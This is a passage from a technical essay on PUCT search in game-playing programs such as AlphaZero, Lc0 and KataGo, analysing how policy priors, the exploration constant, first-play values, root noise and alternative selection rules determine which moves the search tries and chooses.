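| Visits | c | c / sqrt(N) with growth | c / sqrt(N) with c = 1.25 |
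|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.29 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 1.66 | 0.017 | 0.0125 |
| 100,000 | 3.06 | 0.0097 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.20 | 0.0052 | 0.00125 |

Between 800 visits and a million, a constant c would let the prior weight fall by a factor of 35. With growth, it falls by a factor of about nine. The effect on a close decision is larger still, because the crossover budget depends on the square of c. For priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and a value gap of 0.005, the crossover takes 90,000 visits if c stays at 1.25 and about two million if it grows. (Since c now depends on N, one has to guess N, calculate c, apply the crossover formula and repeat until the numbers agree.)

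In *Understanding MuZero*, Hoagy (2022) calculated the extra term as 0.017 after 800 simulations and concluded that it could seemingly be ignored. That figure comes from a base-10 logarithm, but the formula uses the natural logarithm. The mistake makes little difference at 800 visits because both values are tiny, but at a million visits it would give a c of 3.0 instead of 5.2, and so a crossover budget only a third as large.

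### The scale of the values

The effect of c depends on the scale of the search values. If a program records a loss as −1 and a win as 1, every value gap is twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1, so c must double to have the same effect. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, start c at 2.5 in CrazyAra because they adjusted AlphaZero's setting to a scale from −1 to 1.

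The examples so far use c = 1.25 with values from −1 to 1. AlphaZero's settings are equivalent to c = 2.5 on that scale, which makes the crossover budgets four times as large. For priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and a value gap of 0.1, the crossover comes at about 900 visits instead of 225.

An exact conversion must double both the starting value and the logarithm, but Czech and colleagues doubled only the starting value. Lc0's options page, last updated in December 2019, lists a starting value of 3.00, the same base of 19,652 and a logarithm multiplier of 2.00. Later releases may have other defaults. Lc0 also flattened its priors, which brings P1 and P2 closer together and lowers the crossover budget further.

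Cazenave's Go program is at the other extreme, with a constant c of only 0.2, tuned for playing strength at budgets of up to 1,024 simulations. Its network is very small, with fewer than 100,000 parameters, and its values range from 0 to 1. The next table converts all of these settings to the scale from −1 to 1.

| Setting | c / sqrt(N) at 800 visits | c / sqrt(N) at a million visits |
|---|---|---|
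| MuZero formula, converted exactly | 0.091 | 0.0104 |
| CrazyAra (Czech and colleagues) | 0.090 | 0.0064 |
| Lc0, December 2019 | 0.109 | 0.0109 |
| Cazenave's Go program | 0.014 | 0.0004 |

At 800 visits in the first three systems, it takes a value difference of about 0.1, or five percentage points of winning probability, to outweigh a prior lead of 0.5. In Cazenave's program, it takes less than one percentage point. Using a constant from a different program in the crossover formula can easily make the number of visits wrong by a factor of forty.

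In MuZero, the effective constant also changes during the search because the program keeps rescaling its values. In units of the game's own score, the constant is c times the difference between the highest and lowest values in the tree, so a log of the search should include those two values as well as c.

### Choosing the move to play

The crossover budget assumes that the program plays the most visited move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, also let AlphaZero choose moves at random in proportion to their visits, as AlphaGo Zero did early in its training games. With random choice, there is no budget beyond which the prior stops mattering. In the three-move position, the program would still play A or B about 6 percent of the time after 10,000 visits.

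Other rules use the search values directly. Czech and colleagues compare the two most visited moves. If the second has a higher search value than the first, they increase its visit share by twice the value gap times the first move's share. With a gap of 0.2, the second move needs only 60 percent of the first move's visits to be played. The correction has almost no effect when the gap is small. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2, c = 1.25 and a gap of 0.02, it lowers the crossover only from about 5,600 visits to about 5,250.

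Grill and colleagues proposed ignoring the visit counts and sampling the move from the distribution that maximises the objective. A program can compute this distribution at any time from the priors and current search values. In their tests, changing this step alone made little difference. A program can also play the move with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the search value minus, for example, two standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the move's evaluations divided by the square root of its visits, so a move with a high average from only three visits can still have a low bound. Under this rule, the prior affects the final choice only indirectly, by influencing which moves have enough visits to qualify.

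The rules differ most when a move's evaluations improve late in the search. In the earlier example, all three moves had a value of 0.10 for the first 800 simulations, which gave A 560 visits, B 200 and C 40. Then every new evaluation of C returned 0.30. The table shows how many more simulations it takes for each rule to select C. The confidence-bound result assumes that individual evaluations have a standard deviation of 0.3 around these values.

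| Rule | Further simulations before C leads |
|---|---|
| Most visits | 520 |
| Visits corrected by search value | about 320 |
| Largest share in the best distribution | about 20 |
| Highest lower confidence bound | about 17 |

The last two rules react quickly because they act on C's new average after about twenty favorable evaluations. This saves 500 simulations if those evaluations are right, but if the value network has misjudged a feature that all twenty positions share, the program plays a bad move that the visit count would have held back for much longer. The confidence bound gives little protection against this error because its standard error treats the evaluations as independent, and positions that follow from the same move often share many features.

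## Finding the moves the search will never try

The crossover formula doesn't cover moves the search has never visited. Until its first visit, a move's score is only the first-play value plus its exploration bonus, however good the move is. The move's first-visit budget is the number of visits the position needs before that score becomes the highest. For a move with a low prior, this budget can be thousands of times the crossover budget.

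### The first-visit budget

An unvisited move's bonus is c P(a) sqrt(N), and the scores of the other moves lie near the common level, which sinks towards the best search value. The search therefore tries the move once

first-play value + c P(a) sqrt(N) > best search value

If the first-play gap is the best search value minus the first-play value, the first-visit budget is

N ≈ (first-play gap / (c P(a)))²

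This slightly underestimates the wait because the leading moves also have bonuses. If one move holds nearly all the prior, its bonus is about c / sqrt(N), and the untried move's bonus must exceed that amount plus the value gap. This adds at most 2 / P(a) visits to the wait. The table uses c = 1.25 and a first-play gap of 0.3.

| Prior | First-visit budget | With the leader's bonus |
|---|---|---|
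| 0.02 | 144 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 57,600 | 59,600 |
| 0.0001 | 5.76 million | 5.78 million |

The correction matters in short searches. In the three-move example, C had a prior of 0.05 and the best value among the other moves was 0.15. The simple formula gives 6 visits and the corrected formula gives 34, compared with 29 from the hand count.

Halving a move's prior quadruples the number of visits the search needs before it first tries that move. With the same settings, an 800-visit search tries only moves with priors above about 1 percent, and a million-visit search tries only those above about 0.024 percent. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, the average prior is 0.4 percent, so an 800-visit search leaves most of the moves untried.

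An exploration constant that grows during the search delays the crossover from prior to value estimate, but it makes the search try low-prior moves sooner. If c starts at 1.25 and grows according to MuZero's formula, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 470,000 visits to its parent node, compared with 5.8 million if c stays at 1.25.

### Why a move has no visits

A move can have zero visits for several reasons, and more search fixes only one of them, a small but positive prior. The search will eventually visit such a move, though perhaps only at an impractically large budget.

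If a move's prior is exactly zero, its bonus stays at zero, and the search never tries it unless the values of all the other moves fall below the first-play value. A policy network's output formula gives every legal move a positive probability, so an exact zero usually comes from rounding. In the common 16-bit format, this rounding does little harm, because the smallest positive number is about 0.00000006 and a search would need some 16 trillion visits to try a move with that prior. But a program that stored each prior in a single byte would round priors below 0.2 percent to zero, excluding some moves that a search of 15,000 visits could have reached.

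Some programs also exclude moves by rule. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which searches only a sample of the possible actions when there are too many to list. If the program draws 20 samples from the prior, it misses an action with a prior of 0.01 about 82 percent of the time, and searching longer within that sample cannot recover the action. A language-model search that considers only a few sampled continuations has the same limit.

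Lc0 removes moves later, through a feature called smart pruning. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the engine stops searching moves that can't become the best move in the time left. The default factor of 1.33 drops them somewhat earlier than that. Since Lc0 plays the most visited move, pruning rarely changes the choice at the root, but unlikely moves get fewer visits in the search log than the PUCT formula predicts.

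### Missed replies deep in the tree

Like the crossover budget, the first-visit budget counts only visits to the position where the move is available. If three moves in a row each get 5 percent of the visits to the position before them, a million visits at the root leave only 125 for the position after the third move. Under the settings above, that is too few for the search to try a move with a prior of 0.02.

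How soon the search corrects such an omission depends on which side benefits from the missing move. If the opponent has a refutation that the search hasn't tried, the program's own move looks better than it is and attracts more visits, so the search soon visits the resulting position often enough to try the refutation.

PUCT can be very slow to find a sacrifice that works only because of a follow-up with a low prior. Until the search tries the follow-up, the sacrifice looks bad, and its visits grow only with the square root of N, the total number of visits at the root. If the sacrifice has a prior of 0.10 and its value estimate is 0.20 below the best move's, it gets about 0.6 × sqrt(N) visits. If the opponent's reply is also forced, a follow-up with a prior of 0.02 gets its first visit when the root has about 135,000 visits, and one with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit at about nine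 billion.

### Documented blind spots in chess engines

In the best-documented failures, the engine visited the right first move but missed a later move in the line. Sadler (2021), in *Anatomy of a blunder*, examined a game that Lc0 lost to Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, in the final of a computer championship. Lc0 allowed a knight sacrifice that decided the game. On Sadler's computer, Lc0 rejected the sacrifice after about 16,000 positions and recognised its strength only after 8.4 million, having missed a queen offer three moves further into the line. During the game, Lc0 searched only 1.8 million positions before blundering.

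Sadler blames the prior, since giving away a queen for nothing is usually bad and a network learns to expect that. The numbers fit this explanation. With c = 1.25 and a gap of 0.3, a move with a prior below about 0.2 percent would have had no visits even if all 16,000 had reached the position before the queen offer. But Sadler doesn't give the queen move's prior, so the search may instead have tried the move once and misjudged the result.

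In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Lc0 on a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composition with a forced mate in 15 moves. The engine didn't find the mate after searching 60 million positions. The winning first move had a prior of 7.4 percent and received 7.4 percent of the search, or about 4.4 million positions. A knight capture with a prior of 15.8 percent received 92.5 percent of the search. When the researchers played the winning first move for the engine, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions.

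The search had therefore come fairly close. If visits to the winning move kept growing with the square root of total visits, they would reach 5.5 million after about 92 million total visits. This estimate is rough because a search that starts after the first move doesn't divide its visits in exactly the same way. On the third move of the solution, White gives up a knight despite already being behind in material, and the benefit appears only once the search covers the whole mating sequence.

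In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) describe a position from a game against Stockfish in which Lc0 failed to find a forced mate in five after searching more than a million positions. They call this a blind spot of the policy network, but the first move of the mate had a prior of 16.5 percent, against 35.9 percent for the favourite, and the value network rated the two moves almost equally. A move with that prior gets its first visit within the first dozen or so, so the search must have missed or misjudged something later in the line. In another of their positions, the winning queen sacrifice had a prior of 16 percent, against 61 percent for the favourite. The mate was only two moves long, and Lc0 found it after searching 15 positions.

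Search can fail even when it tries the right move. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a puzzle position in which only one king move draws and the others lose. AlphaZero gave the drawing move a low prior, and its value network predicted a win after every move the analysis examined, including the losing ones. More visits to the drawing move would not have distinguished it from the losing moves. Training on games that started from puzzle positions corrected both the prior and the value.

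These failures were all hand-picked, but *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) provides a broader sample. It compared Lc0 with perfect play in about 20.7 million chess endgames with three or four pieces. With a strong network, the highest-prior move threw away a win or a draw in 47,586 of them. With 400 simulations, the number fell to 714. In the search errors the paper studied in detail, the correct moves had priors of about 7 percent or more, so the search tried them early but didn't choose them because its value estimates were inaccurate. Endgames this small have few legal moves and short solutions, which makes tiny priors less of a problem than in a middlegame.

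### How other selection rules treat untried moves

Rosin proved that PUCB, PUCT's theoretical ancestor, tries at most 1.61 sqrt(n) / M* different options in n trials, where M* is the weight the predictor gives the best option. With 800 trials, the limit is 91 options if M* = 0.5 and 455 if M* = 0.1. The second figure is more than the number of legal moves in Go, so the limit is useful only when the predictor already favours the best option.

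The proof compares penalties. PUCB scores an untried option as 1, the maximum reward, minus its penalty. If an option's weight is below M* / (1.61 sqrt(n)), the penalty keeps its score below that of the best option throughout the n trials. The weights add up to 1, so at most 1.61 sqrt(n) / M* options can be above this threshold.

The lemma does not cover PUCT, but the same counting argument works with the first-visit formula. If the first-play gap stays at 0.3 or more and c is 1.25, every move tried within 800 visits must have a prior of at least 0.0085, and at most 118 moves can have a prior that large. Under both rules, the number of moves tried grows no faster than the square root of the budget.

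UCT with a prior, whose bonus for an unvisited move is c sqrt(P(a) ln N), behaves very differently. Setting the bonus equal to the first-play gap gives

N ≈ exp(first-play gap² / (c² P(a)))

The budget now grows exponentially with 1 / P(a). The next table includes the leader's bonus and uses the same constants as before, 1.25 for PUCT and the square root of 2 for UCT.

| Prior | PUCT | Prior-weighted UCT |
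|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 230 | 340 |
| 0.005 | 2,700 | 36,000 |
| 0.001 | 59,600 | 35 billion billion |

If a program instead multiplies UCB1's bonus by the prior, leaving P(a) outside the square root, the exponent grows with 1 / P(a)², and even a move with a prior of 0.02 will practically never be tried. PUCT wastes more visits on moves it has already found to be worse, as the earlier comparison showed, but it reaches unlikely moves far sooner.

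### Changing the first-play value

A program can shorten the wait by assuming a better value for untried moves. AlphaGo Zero's first-play value of 0 counts them as draws, since its values run from −1 to 1. Lc0 starts from the average value of the position itself and subtracts an amount that depends on the total prior of the moves already tried. The reasoning is that the remaining moves have lower priors and are probably worse. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version of the rule:

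first-play value = position's value − 0.2 × sqrt(total prior of the moves tried)

Lc0 uses a default reduction of 0.33. The table compares that reduction with a fixed value of 0 for a move with a prior of 0.01. In both cases, c is 1.25 and one other move has nearly all the remaining prior.

| Value of the leading move | Visits needed, first-play value 0 | Visits needed, reduction of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
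| −0.3 | 13 | 890 |
| 0 | 100 | 890 |
| 0.3 | 760 | 890 |
| 0.8 | 4,300 | 890 |

With a fixed value of 0, the search is broad for the losing side and narrow for the winning side. This helps it find surprising defences but takes many visits. In a lost position with 30 legal moves, the search may use most of its first 30 visits to try each move once, and most positions in the tree never get 30 visits. Lc0's rule treats both sides alike and saves those visits, so a losing side's only good defence can go untried for much longer.

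The meaning of 0 also needs checking. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaZero with values between 0 and 1, so an untried move counts as a certain loss. In a level position, the first-play gap is then 0.5 instead of 0, and the move in the table needs about 1,800 visits instead of 100.

Lc0's newer defaults let the search try low-prior moves sooner. With the reduction of 1.20 from an older list of Lc0 options and the starting c of 3.00 from December 2019, the search first tried a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 1,600 visits to the parent position. The newer defaults start c at 1.75, but c grows faster and the reduction is much smaller, so the same move needs about 520 visits. A move with a prior of 0.001 needs about 14,000, and one with a prior of 0.0001 needs about 170,000. These figures apply to the priors after Lc0 has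 flattened them.

### Flattening the priors with a temperature

Flattening raises each prior to the power 1 / T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 brings the priors closer together. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. One move has a prior of 90 percent, 28 ordinary moves share almost all the rest, and one neglected move has 0.01 percent. The budgets below use the simple formula with c = 1.25 and a first-play gap of 0.3.

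| Temperature | Leading move | 28 ordinary moves together | Neglected move | First-visit budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 5.8 million |
| 1.03 | 88% | 12% | 0.013% | 3.5 million |
| 1.36 | 68% | 32% | 0.084% | 83,000 |
| 2.2 | 30% | 69% | 0.49% | 2,400 |

KataGo uses a policy softmax temperature of 1.03, and only at the root. Lc0's default is 1.36. In 2018 it was 2.2, according to an option list Hanan posted to the engine's forum (*analyzing chess positions with lc0*, 2018).

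A temperature of 1.36 cuts the search budget needed to try the neglected move by a factor of 70, and unlike root noise it can work throughout the tree. But it also raises the combined prior of the ordinary moves from 10 to 32 percent, so the search spends correspondingly more time on moves whose low priors were justified. Flattening the priors can't raise a prior that is exactly zero.

### Adding noise at the root during training

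Training can make an untried move even less likely to be visited in later searches. AlphaGo Zero trains its policy network to match each move's share of visits in its own searches. A move without visits has a target of zero, so training lowers its prior further.

To break this cycle, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the root in self-play. Each move's new prior is 75 percent of its old prior plus 25 percent of a random share. The shares add up to 1 and come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter was 0.03 in Go. Such a low value makes the shares very uneven, so about a dozen of the 362 possible moves on an empty board get most of the noise.

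If c is 1.25 and the first-play gap is 0.3, a move with a negligible prior gets a visit within AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations only if noise raises that prior to about 0.6 percent. This happens in about 3 percent of searches. The move will therefore be tried many times in an opening position that recurs in thousands of training games, but probably not at all in a middlegame position that occurs only once.

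The noise weakens play because it shifts a quarter of the prior from the network's recommendation to moves that are mostly bad. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, argue that it also slows learning, since the program trains on games played by a weaker version of itself. Their alternative, Go-Exploit, starts many self-play games from an archive of earlier positions, so positions deep in the game become roots, where the noise can act on them. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training.

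Programs normally play matches without the noise. Hanan noted that Lc0 turned it off by default, and KataGo omits it from the fast searches that choose most of its moves in self-play. During a match, the noise therefore helps only through what the network learned from it in training.

### Forced playouts in KataGo

Wu noticed in informal tests that a good move suggested by noise could get a poor first evaluation and then no further visits. This happens because PUCT halves a move's bonus after one visit. Even if the move's value equals the old first-play value, the search needs four times as many total visits to try it a second time as it needed to try it once. With KataGo's c of 1.1, a noisy prior of 0.02 and a gap of 0.3, the second visit requires about 740 total visits. A poor first evaluation widens the gap and raises that number.

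KataGo therefore forces more visits, which it calls playouts, to any root move that has already had one. The minimum is

sqrt(2 × P(a) × N)

where P(a) includes the noise. For a prior of 0.02, the rule forces the second visit as soon as N exceeds 25, and at N = 600 the move must have about five. The minimum grows with the square root of N, so the forced share of the search shrinks as the budget grows.

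Most of these visits go to bad moves, and training on them would teach the network to assign those moves more probability. KataGo therefore removes the visits from the training data afterwards, a step called policy target pruning. It keeps the count of the most visited move and subtracts up to the forced number of visits from each of the others, as long as the subtraction doesn't raise a move's PUCT score to that of the most visited one. It then drops any move left with a single visit.

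In a training run without either feature, KataGo needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. The run removed both at once, so we can't tell which one helped. Forced playouts also do nothing for a move that hasn't had its first visit. To help such moves get one, KataGo sets the first-play reduction to zero at the root whenever noise is on. If the best move's value is close to the position's average, an unvisited move then gets its first visit after about 1 / P(a) root visits, or 1,000 for a prior of 0.001. With the usual reduction of 0.2, it would take about 35,000.

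### Sampling candidates in Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka and colleagues took a different approach that avoids visiting every move. They start from a case in which looking only at the most likely moves makes the program worse. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Picking a move at random according to the priors earns 0.2 on average, but a search with two simulations that examines the two most likely moves and plays the better one always earns 0.

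Gumbel AlphaZero instead samples its candidate moves from the prior without replacement. It does this by adding Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each move's prior and keeping the moves with the highest sums. In the example, a sample of two moves includes the good move 49 percent of the time. The program plays the good move whenever it is sampled, so the average result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

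With more simulations, the program narrows down the candidates in rounds. For 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four rounds of about 50 simulations each. Each candidate gets about three visits in the first round, and then the program drops the worse half. The remaining eight get about six more visits each, the best four of those about twelve more, and the last two 25 more. A sampled move with a low prior therefore gets as many visits in the first round as the move with the highest prior.

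The score that decides which moves survive is the sum of the Gumbel number, the logarithm of the prior, and a multiple of the search value. The multiple is 50 plus the highest visit count, so the prior matters less as the search goes on. Danihelka and colleagues proved that, if the search values are correct, the move chosen this way is on average at least as good as one drawn from the prior. AlphaZero's search doesn't guarantee this when it leaves moves untried.

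The Gumbel method also changes the training target. Each unvisited move gets an estimate of the position's overall value, so the target doesn't treat the move as worthless just because the search skipped it. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which calls the Gumbel method a canonical modern version of tree search, describes how this estimate blends the value network's output with the average value of the visited moves, weighted by their priors.

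In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned with two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded the older methods in full-size Go and chess, where those methods already worked well. The benefit is largest when the budget is small compared with the number of legal moves.

The method still leaves blind spots. In the 30-move position from the temperature table, a sample of 16 includes the neglected move in about 2 percent of searches. Each new search in training gives the move another chance, but a move excluded at the start of a search stays excluded throughout it. Danihelka and colleagues set the Gumbel noise to zero when they evaluated the program in Go, which makes the candidates the moves with the highest priors. A program that plays matches this way with 16 candidates can never choose the policy network's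 seventeenth-ranked move, even with a budget large enough for PUCT to have tried it.

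## What the value estimate is made of

A long search plays the move with the highest search value, Q(a), which depends on both the value network and the policy network. Q(a) is an average over all the positions the search evaluated after move a. The value network supplies most of those evaluations, and the priors at the positions below a help determine which positions the search reaches and how often. Comparing root priors with root values can't reveal this part of the policy network's influence.

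### One value network and two reply priors

Suppose a program must choose between two moves, M and B, each with a prior of 0.5. Every evaluation after B is −0.30 for the program. After M, the opponent has a strong reply, X, which leaves the program at −0.50, and a weak reply, Y, which leaves it at −0.10. The value network rates the position right after M at −0.10, as if the opponent were going to play Y. As before, c is 1.25 and an untried move has a first-play value of 0.

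The table gives the search value of M for two policy networks that differ only in the prior they give to X.

| Visits to M | Q(M) if X has a prior of 0.60 | Q(M) if X has a prior of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| 50 | −0.44 | −0.10 |
| 200 | −0.47 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.48 | −0.41 |
| 10,000 | −0.50 | −0.49 |

With a prior of 0.01, the search doesn't try X until M has had 217 visits, and each evaluation up to then is −0.10. X then receives every visit for a long time, but the early evaluations stay in the average, so Q(M) falls to −0.30, the value of B, only when M has had 434 visits.

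An 800-simulation search therefore plays B if X has a prior of 0.60 and M if X has a prior of 0.01. B and M have equal priors, so B can overtake M only once M's value has dropped to −0.30, which takes about 870 simulations when X's prior is 0.01. In both cases the root priors and all the value network's outputs are the same, and the program plays the move with the higher search value. Someone reading the root statistics would attribute the choice to the value network, but the prior on X, the opponent's reply, made the difference.

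*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes PUCT's tactical blindness to this mechanism. It argues that the policy network gives almost no probability to refutations that were rare in self-play, so PUCT would need an impractical number of simulations to try them. The mechanism is real, but the paper's tournament is weak evidence of how much it hurts PUCT's play. A newly evolved search rule meant to escape such blind spots scored 508.91 and PUCT scored 508.05, a difference smaller than the stated uncertainty of 1.12 in PUCT's rating.

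### Positions near the edge of the tree

More search corrected Q(M) by giving the reply position more visits, but it also adds new positions further down, which start with one visit each. If the favourite move at every position takes half of that position's visits, a search of 800 simulations follows its main line for about ten moves, and a search of a million follows it for about twenty. In both searches, the last five positions on the line have about 30 visits or fewer. With 32 visits, the value estimate can overrule a prior of 0.8 only if the value gap is at least 0.27, as calculated earlier. So a larger budget moves the region that the prior controls further from the root but doesn't remove it.

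Nearly all new evaluations come from this region. Each simulation ends at a newly added position, usually below others with few visits, so the prior mostly determined the last few moves leading to it.

An experiment in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* is consistent with this. Grill and colleagues replaced PUCT's choice at every position in the tree with a random draw from the distribution that maximises the objective. On the Atari game Ms Pacman with 50 simulations per move, this change accounted for most of the improvement over standard MuZero. Using the same distribution only as the training target made no noticeable difference at that budget. They suggest the change helps even at high budgets because deeper positions still have few simulations. They ran this comparison on one game, with a scaled-down MuZero, and did not test the explanation separately.

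A low visit count also biases the average. A position's early visits include inferior moves, and those results stay in the average, so the search slightly underrates the position for the player to move. When that player is the opponent, the search overrates the program's previous move. In the table, M's value with the better prior is still −0.47 after 200 visits, although the correct value is −0.50.

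### Recomputing values from the leaves upward

Priors affect Q by influencing which positions the search evaluates and how much each evaluation counts in the average. RMCTS, the algorithm introduced in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, handles these two effects separately. It first divides each position's simulations among the moves in proportion to their priors, ignoring values. Then it works back from the leaves to the root. At each position, it calculates the distribution over moves that maximises the objective and weights the moves' values by it.

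The paper illustrates this with a one-player game. Going left at the start ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. The priors are uniform at both choices, c is 1 and the budget is 1,003 simulations. If the program weighted the scores at the second choice by their priors, going right would be worth (−3 + 2) / 2 = −0.5, and the program would go left. RMCTS gives the −3 branch a weight of 0.4 percent, so going right is worth 1.98 and gets 98.4 percent of the final distribution at the start.

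In the example with M and B, if M has 200 visits and X has a prior of 0.01, RMCTS gives X one or two visits, whereas PUCT gives it none. Because X looks so good for the opponent, the recalculation then gives it 78 percent of the weight, and M's value is −0.41 instead of −0.10. Most of that value depends on one or two outputs of the value network, so if the network is wrong about X, M's value will be wrong too. PUCT would keep revisiting X and evaluating positions beyond it before X dominated the average.

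In the paper's test, RMCTS and the PUCT search played the board game Othello against each other using the same network. With 256 simulations each, RMCTS lost by an average of 4.0 discs over 64 games. With 512 simulations against PUCT's 256, RMCTS won by 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time, because it evaluates positions in large batches. According to the paper, RMCTS probably lost at equal budgets because its tree doesn't adapt to the values it finds.

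### Finished games

When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the actual result replaces the value network's output. This also weakens the prior's influence, because actual results tend to be far apart. A win and a loss differ by 2, the largest possible gap, so with c = 1.25 the crossover formula gives fewer than two visits, whatever the priors are. For a win and a draw, it gives at most about six. The prior still affects how long the search takes to first try a move, but once the search has tried both moves, a decisive result settles the choice almost immediately.

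Noughts and crosses lasts at most nine moves, so even a modest search reaches finished games on most lines, and neither network matters much. A typical game of Go lasts about 150 moves. From an opening position, a main line of ten or twenty moves stops far short of the end, so almost every evaluation is a prediction. Near the end of the game, with the same search budget, many evaluations are actual results. Measurements of which network has more influence on the choice of move can therefore differ between the opening and the endgame.

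For a finite game without chance, a short argument shows what happens as the budget grows without limit, provided every prior is positive and c is fixed:

1. At a position where every move ends the game, the move values are exact.
2. The visits to each inferior move grow only with sqrt(N), so its share approaches zero and the position's average value approaches its true value.
3. One level up, the move values are now correct in the limit, so the same reasoning applies there, and so on up to the root.

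The value network's evaluation of each position, made when the position joined the tree, has a weight of only 1 / N, so its influence also disappears as N grows. In this limit, the program plays a best move whatever the two networks contain, but we can't tell from the argument how long that takes.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Published proofs cover selection rules other than PUCT, in the harder case where results are random. The best-known one, Kocsis and Szepesvári's 2006 proof that UCT eventually chooses the right move, is incomplete, though UCT may still converge. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced the gap to a lemma that requires a kind of independence that results inside a search tree don't have. The proof needs large deviations from the average result to be exponentially rare. They can be at the bottom of the tree, where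 results are independent. Higher up, each result depends on choices the search made below, and large deviations become rare much more slowly.

Shah and colleagues repaired the argument by changing the rule. They replaced the logarithm in UCT's bonus with a power of N, so that the bonus is proportional to

N^(1/4) / sqrt(n(a))

For a search of fixed depth H, they proved that the expected error in the root value is at most

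discount^H × (largest leaf error) + a term that shrinks as 1 / sqrt(N)

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Only the bound's second term shrinks with more simulations. With a discount of 0.99 and a depth of 20, the error after an unlimited search could still be as much as 82 percent of the value network's largest error. Board-game programs normally don't discount the final result, which corresponds to a factor of 1. In that case, the bound would guarantee no improvement over the value network unless the search reached finished games. This is a worst-case bound, and the real error may be much smaller.

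Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero's bonus, with its factor of sqrt(N) / n(a), is qualitatively similar to theirs. However, their rule has no prior and their theorem does not cover PUCT. Later proofs have the same limitation:

- Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the result to problems where a move can have several random outcomes.
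- Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended it to programs that avoid risk instead of maximising the average result.

*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) comes closer. It gives a convergence guarantee for a search that uses learned values and priors in games where players move at the same time. But that search chooses moves by regret matching rather than PUCT. Regret matching favours moves that would have done better in the past. The search also mixes in a fixed amount of uniformly random exploration, so every move gets tried regularly, whatever its prior.

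None of these proofs covers PUCT with a learned prior. For games without chance, the argument about finished games covers that case in principle, but it doesn't establish how quickly the estimate converges, and convergence can be extremely slow. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed AlphaGo's rule on a chain of choices where the player can stop or continue at each step. In a chain of 20 steps, stopping at once earns 0.95, stopping one step later earns 0.90, and so on down to 0. Continuing all 20 times earns 1.

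All rewards are actual results, so there are no value-network errors, and the prior gives both moves a probability of 0.5. Yet the search keeps stopping early because every later stop it has tried gives a smaller reward. At each level, the visits to "continue" grow only with the square root of the visits to that level, and the square root is applied again at each deeper level. For 20 steps and an exploration constant of 4, Orseau and Munos's formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search first reaches the reward of 1. (Their worked example gives 2^2048, which doesn't follow from the formula.) An exhaustive search of a binary tree of that depth would need only about a million.

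A similar bound has been proved for a rule with the same form of bonus as Shah and colleagues', even though that rule provably converges. The proven convergence rate of 1 / sqrt(N) omits a constant that can be enormous in a deep tree. The bounds assume that the search may revisit finished games, so on this chain they would not apply to a program that never did.

A good prior would also solve the problem. If the policy network gave "continue" nearly all the probability at each step, the search could follow the chain to the end within a few dozen simulations. In a deep game, the prior can determine whether the search ever finds the best result, even if every evaluation is exact.

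### How training mixes the two networks

The networks also influence each other during training. AlphaGo Zero trains its policy output on the visit counts of its own searches and its value output on the winners of the resulting games. The next round of games uses the updated network if it wins more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best one.

The visit distribution depends on search values, so each round of training incorporates some of the value network's evaluations into the prior. The earlier three-move example shows how quickly this can happen. Moves A, B and C have search values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The table assumes that these values stay fixed, every search has 100 visits and the policy network learns the visit shares exactly.

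| Rounds of training | Prior of A | Prior of B | Prior of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% | 72% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% | 88% |

After one round, C has the highest prior, and after three rounds the program would play it without any search. Someone testing the finished system would attribute the choice to the policy network, although the preference came from value estimates in earlier searches. Real training is slower and less exact because the network has to fit millions of positions at once.

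The priors also influence the value network, which learns from games played by searches that the priors shaped. It therefore predicts the result of a game between two copies of the program, not the result of perfect play. In the example with M and B, the value network rated the position after M at −0.10, as if the opponent would overlook X. Training could produce this error if X has a low prior and the searches rarely find it, because the opponent then rarely plays X in self-play and M gets better results than it should. The policy and value networks then agree about M, but their agreement is not independent evidence because both learned from the same flawed games.

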